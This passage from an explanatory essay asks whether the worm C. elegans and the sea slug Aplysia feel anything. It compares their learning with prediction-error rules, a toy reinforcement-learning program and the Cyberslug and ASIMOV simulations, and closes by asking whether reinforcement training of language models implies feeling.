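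New findings have therefore changed the verdicts very little. The maze experiment challenged the claim that worms lack spatial memory, but Klein and Barron now rely mainly on how the worm handles competing drives. A successful trace-conditioning experiment would matter to Ginsburg and Jablonka but not to someone who thinks feeling requires a cortex. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, finds no agreement on whether any invertebrate is conscious, or on a method that could settle it. He proposes looking for groups of abilities that consciousness helps with in humans, then testing whether masking a stimulus disrupts the same group in other animals. Behavioural evidence would then count for more, but the worm and the slug have so far shown few of the abilities such a test would need.

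Of these theories, the strictly cortical ones give the clearest necessary condition for feeling, but anyone who accepts one must also deny feeling to bees, octopuses and probably fish.

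## How do the worm and the slug compare with simple artificial learners?

Much of the slug's nervous system is unmapped, so a theorist can suppose that something in the unmapped part produces feeling. A learning program has no unmapped part, because anyone can read all of it. If a program learned by the same rule as a slug and felt nothing, the rule alone could not be enough to make a slug feel. To compare them, we need to know which rules programs and animals follow.

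### Learning from errors

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a cue's strength changes in proportion to the prediction error: ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV). Suppose a tone comes before food, the learning rate αβ is 0.3, and the greatest strength the food can support, λ, is 1.

| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Gain | Strength after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
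| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

On the fourth trial, a light comes on with the tone. The light starts with no strength, but the tone already predicts 0.657 of the outcome, which leaves an error of 0.343. The light therefore gains 0.3 × 0.343, or about 0.103, compared with 0.3 if it had been presented alone. This reduced learning is called blocking, and further training does not undo it. The remaining 0.343 is split equally between the two cues, so the light never gets above about 0.17. If both cues had been present from the start, each would have approached 0.5.

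The error can also be negative. If the food stops coming, λ falls to 0, and a tone with a strength of 0.657 loses about 0.197 on the next trial.

Activity-dependent facilitation, the mechanism by which a slug's sensory neuron responds more to serotonin if it has just fired, has no error term in its basic form. Leaving out the chemistry, we can write it as:

ΔW = k × (recent firing) × (serotonin)

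W is the strength of the synapse and k sets the speed of learning. If k is 0.3 and the other two terms are 1, every pairing adds 0.3 to W. Suppose an experimenter has already paired a touch on the siphon with shock and now adds a touch on the mantle shelf. The synapse for the second touch gains the full 0.3, because the rule has no term for what the animal has already learned about the first touch.

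A real synapse cannot strengthen indefinitely, so its gains probably shrink as it nears some maximum. Multiplying the rule by (1 − W) produces this slowing, and the weight of a single cue then rises to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.657 over the first three trials, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. So a learning curve that levels off is not evidence that an animal computes a prediction error. Telling the two rules apart requires a second cue, because each synapse has its own maximum, whereas all the cues in the Rescorla–Wagner model share one.

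### Building blocking from a slug's circuit

In 1984 Robert Hawkins and Eric Kandel suggested that habituation, sensitization and classical conditioning might be a cellular "alphabet" from which nervous systems build more complex learning. They explained how known parts of the *Aplysia* circuit could produce several features of conditioning found in mammals. They ran no simulations, according to the lecture slides *invertebrate learning* (2007), but Mark Gluck and Richard Thompson simulated Hawkins and Kandel's proposal in 1987.

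Dean Buonomano, Douglas Baxter and John Byrne published a later model in 1990. Raymond, Byrne and Buonomano explain how it works in *Cellular and Network Schemes for Higher-Order Features of Classical Conditioning*. The network has two sensory neurons, one for each cue, and a motor neuron that produces the withdrawal. Shock excites a facilitatory neuron, which strengthens the synapses of any sensory neuron that has just fired. Each sensory neuron connects to both the motor neuron and the facilitatory neuron, so pairing a cue with shock strengthens both connections.

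This arrangement produces second-order conditioning, in which a learned cue trains a second cue. Once the first cue has a strong connection to the facilitatory neuron, it can excite that neuron without a shock. If the second cue then comes just before the first, the second cue's synapses grow stronger too.

The same connection also produces blocking. When the trained cue and a new one arrive together, the trained cue immediately excites the facilitatory neuron. The facilitating signal then coincides with the new cue instead of following it by a moment, and an untrained sensory neuron does not learn at that timing. When the shock arrives, the facilitatory neuron has just fired and responds weakly or not at all, so the new cue gains little. The trained cue no longer gets an effective shock either, but it keeps its strength in the model because trained sensory neurons can learn even when the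 signal comes with no delay.

The slug's circuit produces the effect of a prediction error through timing and fatigue rather than subtraction. Rabbits seem to do something closer to subtraction. Raymond and colleagues describe evidence that once a rabbit has learned to blink at a cue, output from its cerebellum inhibits the pathway that reports the unconditioned stimulus. When experimenters prevented this inhibition, the rabbits learned about a second cue that they would otherwise have ignored. The slug's circuit also differs from the Rescorla–Wagner rule when an expected shock fails to arrive. In the rule, the error turns negative and weakens the cue's association with the shock. A fatigued facilitatory neuron sends no negative signal, so the slug would need some other process, such as habituation, to stop responding.

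The evidence from real slugs is mixed. In the dissected preparation that showed second-order conditioning, extinguishing the response to the first cue also extinguished the response to the second. Raymond and colleagues take this as a sign that the animal had linked the two cues directly. The result fits the circuit less well, because in the circuit the second cue strengthens its own connection to the motor neuron, and that connection should remain when the first cue loses its effect.

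For blocking, they cite experiments on the land slug *Limax* and on honeybees but none on *Aplysia*. An early critique, *Changes of Membrane Currents During Learning*, objected that nobody had clearly distinguished the *Limax* result from the combined effects of the separate stimuli. Experimenters later reported blocking in the sea slug *Hermissenda*. So some molluscs probably show blocking, and the model explains how *Aplysia* could, but the model is not evidence that *Aplysia* does.

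### Rewards that come later

The Rescorla–Wagner model treats each trial as a single moment, and this gives it trouble with second-order conditioning. If a light comes with a trained tone and no food follows, the error is negative, so the light should come to signal the absence of food. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that compares predictions from one moment to the next. Its temporal-difference error is:

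δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the reward predicted at this moment, V(next) is the reward predicted a moment later, and r is any reward received in between. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food worth 1 arrives. The learning rate is 0.3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the first run, the food raises the tone's value to 0.3 and the light gains nothing. On the second run, the tone already predicts some food, so when it sounds, the error is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the light's value rises to 0.081 before the food arrives. With more training, the error at the food shrinks towards zero and the error at the first cue grows. Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in monkeys in the 1990s. Their dopamine neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly, later fired at the cue that predicted it, and briefly stopped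 firing when expected juice did not come.

A program needs very little to learn from the consequences of its own actions. The following one chooses between left and right, and earns a reward for going right:

```
value of left = 0, value of right = 0
repeat:
    choose the action with the higher value (one time in ten, choose at random)
    reward = 1 if the action was right, otherwise 0
    value of action = value of action + 0.3 × (reward − value of action)
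```

The bracketed term in the last line is a prediction error without the look-ahead. If the two values are equal, the program picks at random. After three rewarded turns to the right, the value of turning right is 0.657, and from then on the program goes right almost every time.

This program passes tests that neither the worm nor the slug has passed. A yoked copy, which receives the same rewards as the program whatever it chooses, might settle on either side, so a large group of yoked copies would have no overall preference for right. The program also passes the strict test of training opposite actions, as guinea pigs have. If the experimenter starts rewarding left instead, the value of right falls and the program switches to left.

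The program would fail the test in which a reward becomes worthless. It stores how much reward each action has brought but not what the reward was, so it would keep going to the right until it had tried the worthless reward. A few more lines would fix this by storing the chance that each action brings food and the current worth of food, then multiplying the two before each choice. A program of perhaps ten lines would then meet Rolls's criterion for working towards a goal.

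In B51, the neuron that makes a slug's bites more likely to take food in, dopamine that arrives just after a burst of firing makes further bursts easier. This resembles the last line of the program with the subtraction left out:

change in excitability = k × (recent burst) × (dopamine)

Both rules strengthen only what was active shortly before the reward. The program stops changing when rewards match its predictions, and unlearns when they fall short. But on the simple reading of the B51 results, the cell would keep changing with every reward until it reached some limit, and the rule would not reverse the change when rewards stopped. The living slug may have other cells that do this.

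### Does either animal compute a prediction error?

Nobody has shown that the worm or *Aplysia* follows the Rescorla–Wagner rules. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* states that these rules hold in many species, including arthropods, flatworms and molluscs. That may be a fair broad summary, but it doesn't establish that the rules hold in *Aplysia* specifically, and nematodes are not flatworms.

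The best evidence from the worm is the blocking experiment by Merritt and colleagues, in which worms may have formed the second memory but failed to use it. *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* describes a simulated agent with a similar design. The agent connects each landmark to reward by temporal-difference learning, and the landmarks compete when it selects which to follow. Such an agent could respond weakly to the second cue because that cue lost the competition, even if the agent had learned about it well.

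The missing experiment in the slug would test whether dopamine release depends on whether food is expected. Experimenters could teach a slug that a touch on the lips always comes before food, then measure how much dopamine reaches B51 when food arrives with and without the touch. If the slug computes a prediction error, expected food should release less dopamine than unexpected food, and a touch without food should push dopamine below its usual level. If food releases the same amount whether or not the touch comes first, dopamine signals only that food has arrived.

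The five-line program therefore has something that neither animal is known to have. Schroeder counts a brain signal as a reward signal only if it follows the rules of reinforcement learning theory. By that standard alone, the case for a reward signal is stronger in the program than in *Aplysia*, but few people would conclude that the program, rather than *Aplysia*, enjoys its rewards.

### A simulated slug with an appetite

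The five-line program has no equivalent of a slug's need for food. Rhanor Gillette's group at the University of Illinois has built programs that include hunger, based on the predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*. Brown, Caetano-Anollés and colleagues (2018) described the first, Cyberslug, in *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation*.

Cyberslug moves around a virtual arena containing two kinds of prey: Hermi, which is good to eat, and Flab, which is noxious. Both give off betaine, a chemical that signals food, and each also has its own smell. The program learns each smell's value with a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule that uses a separate prediction error for each smell instead of a shared one, so learning about one smell should not block learning about the other.

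Cyberslug represents hunger with a variable called nutrition, which shrinks by 0.05 per cent at each time step, halving in about 1,400 steps, and rises by 0.3 with each meal. The program combines hunger, the smell of betaine and the learned value of each prey into a single number, the appetitive state. Cyberslug turns towards a smell when this number is above 0.245 and away when it is below. This rule follows the proposal that activity in the real animal's feeding network decides which way it turns.

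The researchers switched learning and hunger on and off in an arena with ten Flabs and three Hermis. Without the hunger mechanism, eating never made Cyberslug full. The table gives averages from six runs of 150,000 steps.

| Learning | Hunger and fullness | Prey eaten | Share that were Hermi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 701 | 21% |
| On | Off | 708 | 21% |
| Off | On | 119 | 24% |
| On | On | 92 | 83% |

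What Cyberslug learned affected its choices only because it also had a need that could be more or less satisfied. A version that was never full ate whatever it met, however well it had learned that Flab was bad. A version that could become full ate mostly Hermi and attacked Flab mainly when it was close to starving.

Cyberslug reproduces the slug's choices well, partly because the researchers adjusted its constants over many trials. The model includes the supposed effects of pain on learning, but not pain itself. In 2012, Hirayama and colleagues wrote that they had to postulate pathways carrying reward from the feeding network to the senses. Cyberslug's reward signal therefore represents something that biologists had inferred in the slug but not found.

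Brown and colleagues write that their simulation, Cyberslug, implements essential elements of a primitive "anoetic" consciousness, a moment-to-moment awareness without knowledge or self-reflection. They draw on work by Panksepp and others who think such a state drives basic motivation in animals. If being in that state means combining needs, senses and memory to guide action, Cyberslug has some of its elements. But the simulation cannot show whether a system that combines them feels anything. Brown and colleagues also say that truly sentient virtual beings may not yet exist, though they define sentience by empathic communication and abstract thought, a much higher standard than feeling hungry.

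### Addiction in a few equations

The group's next program, ASIMOV, adds pain and a more elaborate reward system. In *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision*, Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette (2020) gave the program two simulated neurons that adapt to reward. The first amplifies the reward and passes it to the second through a connection that weakens with use. The second neuron's activity is called "reward experience" and can be positive or negative. High reward experience reduces appetite, and reward and pain inhibit each other.

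The researchers then added a drug, which gave a very large reward but no nutrition. ASIMOV usually found it by accident while chasing prey nearby, and soon ate it often. As the connection between the two neurons weakened, each dose had less effect, and reward experience fell below zero between doses. When the researchers removed the drug, ASIMOV went into withdrawal and ate both kinds of prey almost indiscriminately. When they later returned the drug's smell without its reward, ASIMOV immediately sought it out again, then gradually stopped as the learned value faded.

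The drug also changed how the program responded to a painful stimulus. After a dose, ASIMOV turned towards the stimulus even when it was full enough that it would normally have turned away. During withdrawal, it turned away however hungry it was.

ASIMOV's withdrawal meets the four signs of an emotional state that Anderson and Adolphs proposed for animals: it outlasts its cause, is more severe after a larger reward, is negative, and changes responses to unrelated things, such as food and pain. Most people would still say that ASIMOV feels nothing. Its "reward experience" is only a variable, which could be renamed x without changing how the program runs. If ASIMOV feels nothing, the four signs are not enough for feeling, and even a slug or worm that clearly showed all four would need further evidence that it feels.

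Reinforcement and the lasting bad state are also separate in ASIMOV. Gribkova and colleagues explain that negative reward experience affects only the appetitive state, and that the learned value of the drug's smell is what mainly drives the program to seek it. The state that most resembles misery therefore contributes little to learning. If animals work in a similar way, a reward signal could train an animal while a separate process produced whatever the animal felt. But the reward circuit is partly invented. The researchers compare it to a reward region in the mammalian brain, and their evidence for addiction in invertebrates comes from flatworms, crayfish and other animals, so the model demonstrates what simple parts can do better than it describes a sea slug.

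The group has since moved on to a "CyberOctopus". According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *New approach adds a memory module to artificial intelligence* (2024), it combines learning rules based on a sea slug's with a memory for episodes, and can map landmarks and find its way around obstacles. Barron and Klein excluded the worm from consciousness because it seems to have no model of the space around it. A program that maps landmarks comes closer to having such a model than the worm or *Aplysia* has been shown to, although their theory also requires the model to be centred on the agent's own body.

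### Controllers borrowed from the worm

In 2018 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and Radu Grosu adapted the circuit that makes a worm back away when its dish is tapped. They kept the pattern of connections and had a computer search for the connection strengths that earned the most reward. The adapted circuit learned to balance a simulated pendulum and park a small robot. Two years later Lechner, Hasani and other colleagues used 19 simulated neurons, arranged in layers loosely based on the worm's wiring, to steer a car along a road. A conventional network first processed the camera images, and the whole system learned by copying human drivers.

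These controllers weaken the idea that skilled behaviour needs a large brain, but they are less informative about reinforcement. In the 2018 work, no reward signal entered the circuit. A separate search program scored whole attempts and kept the settings that did well, much as natural selection keeps successful animals without rewarding them. This counts as reinforcement in the wide sense, because the circuit's behaviour changed as a result of its consequences, but the circuit received no reward that it could have felt, even if it were capable of feeling.

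### Animals and programs side by side

| | *C. elegans* | *Aplysia* | Five-line program | ASIMOV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Mostly about cues; no prediction error shown | About cues and its own actions; no prediction error shown | About its own actions, from prediction errors | About smells, from prediction errors |
| Needs | Must eat to live | Must eat to live | None | A hunger variable |
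| Body | Yes | Yes | None | A simulated position and sensors |
| Lasting states | Minutes of roaming or fleeing | Days of sensitization and conditioned fear | Stored values only | Withdrawal and craving |
| Parts | 302 neurons | About 20,000 neurons | Two stored numbers | A small set of equations |

The programs are ahead on learning, since they demonstrably compute an error and the animals may not. Lasting states are also easy to produce in a program, because a variable can keep its value for as long as the computer runs. If the animals feel and the programs don't, the difference is more likely to lie in the other three rows.

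The animals' parts are far more complicated than the program's. Changing one number in the program takes a single instruction, while the corresponding change in B51 involves receptors, calcium, at least two kinases and probably the regulation of genes. But much of this cellular machinery serves purposes other than learning, such as keeping the cell alive, and liver cells are complex too. Anyone who thinks this complexity matters for feeling has to explain which part matters and why.

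It is harder to dismiss the fact that the animals have bodies and needs. A slug that doesn't eat eventually dies, but ASIMOV can't starve, even though it behaves as if it were hungry when its nutrition variable gets low. Putting the program in a robot that had to find its own electricity could narrow this difference, though people who think needs are essential disagree about whether that would be enough.

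### If a few lines of code could feel

If reinforcement were enough to produce feeling, the five-line program would feel something each time it went right and got its reward. That is very hard to believe, so reinforcement is not enough.

This argument is better than the one from the worm and the slug because the program clearly learns from consequences and has no unmapped parts. It is also easier to believe that two stored numbers feel nothing than that an animal feels nothing. The argument still rests on a judgement about what is credible rather than on a proof, but anyone who rejects that judgement must attribute feelings to a lot of ordinary software.

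Like the argument from the animals, the argument from the program counts against Panksepp's view but not Prinz's. Prinz could say that the program has a crude valence marker. He could also say that it has none, because a marker must attach to a representation of something, and a stored number for "right" represents too little.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of small animals and of programs, argued in 2014 that existing reinforcement-learning programs have a very small but nonzero ethical importance, which is close to the conclusion that others find absurd. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he responds to a critic who points out that puffs of serotonin on a single neuron can reproduce sensitization in the slug *Aplysia*, and who asks whether that neuron is sentient. Tomasik replies that one should look at the whole system, since stimulating a single pain fibre from a human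 would not look like suffering either. He adds that sensitization roughly resembles the human experience of becoming jumpy after a fright, and so may have "traces of moral importance" even though most of what accompanies the human experience is missing.

His reply assumes that sentience comes in degrees, with no point at which a system becomes too simple to have any, and that what matters morally is what a system does, at a fairly abstract level. Someone who accepts both assumptions has no reason to deny moral importance to systems simpler than the slug, though the five-line program would matter much less because it has almost no surrounding system to give its reward a meaning. The reply will be less helpful to someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the program feels anything, because a resemblance to jumpiness is not evidence that any jumpiness is felt. The view is also awkward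 in practice, because an ordinary computer can run the program's loop millions of times a second. Even a tiny moral importance could add up, and it is unclear whether a million repetitions should count as a million rewards.

Others answer the argument by tying consciousness or feeling to life. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose their hallmarks of consciousness only for living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and Solms connects feeling with keeping the body within safe limits. On views like these, the program is not a counterexample, because it isn't alive and has no body to keep within such limits.

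Requiring life or bodily regulation as well as reinforcement allows the slug to feel while ruling out the program, but it means reinforcement alone is not sufficient. Life by itself is a weak addition, because experimenters can train the isolated B51 neuron and the rat's severed spinal cord, which are both alive. Bodily regulation is a better one, because a neuron in a dish maintains only itself. But a bacterium regulates its internal chemistry and swims towards food, so a defender who wants to exclude bacteria needs a further condition, perhaps that a nervous system must track the body's needs and use them to choose between actions. The worm and the slug might both meet that condition. The defender would still have to explain why meeting it with living cells should produce a feeling when meeting it with a battery and a processor would not.

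The same reasoning applies to large language models, which developers now train partly by reinforcement learning. They score a model's answers and adjust its connections so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This training is no better evidence of feeling in a large model than in a program with two numbers. As with the controllers based on the worm, the score acts on the network from outside, and a finished model normally receives no score when people use it. Brown and Birch wrote in 2025 that a habit an animal learns through feeling can later run without feeling. Similarly, even if a model felt something during training, its later behaviour would not reveal it. A large model might have other features that matter, such as the common framework for comparing needs, memories and possible actions that Klein and Barron described in 2025, but on Seth's view it would lack feeling however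 its developers trained it.
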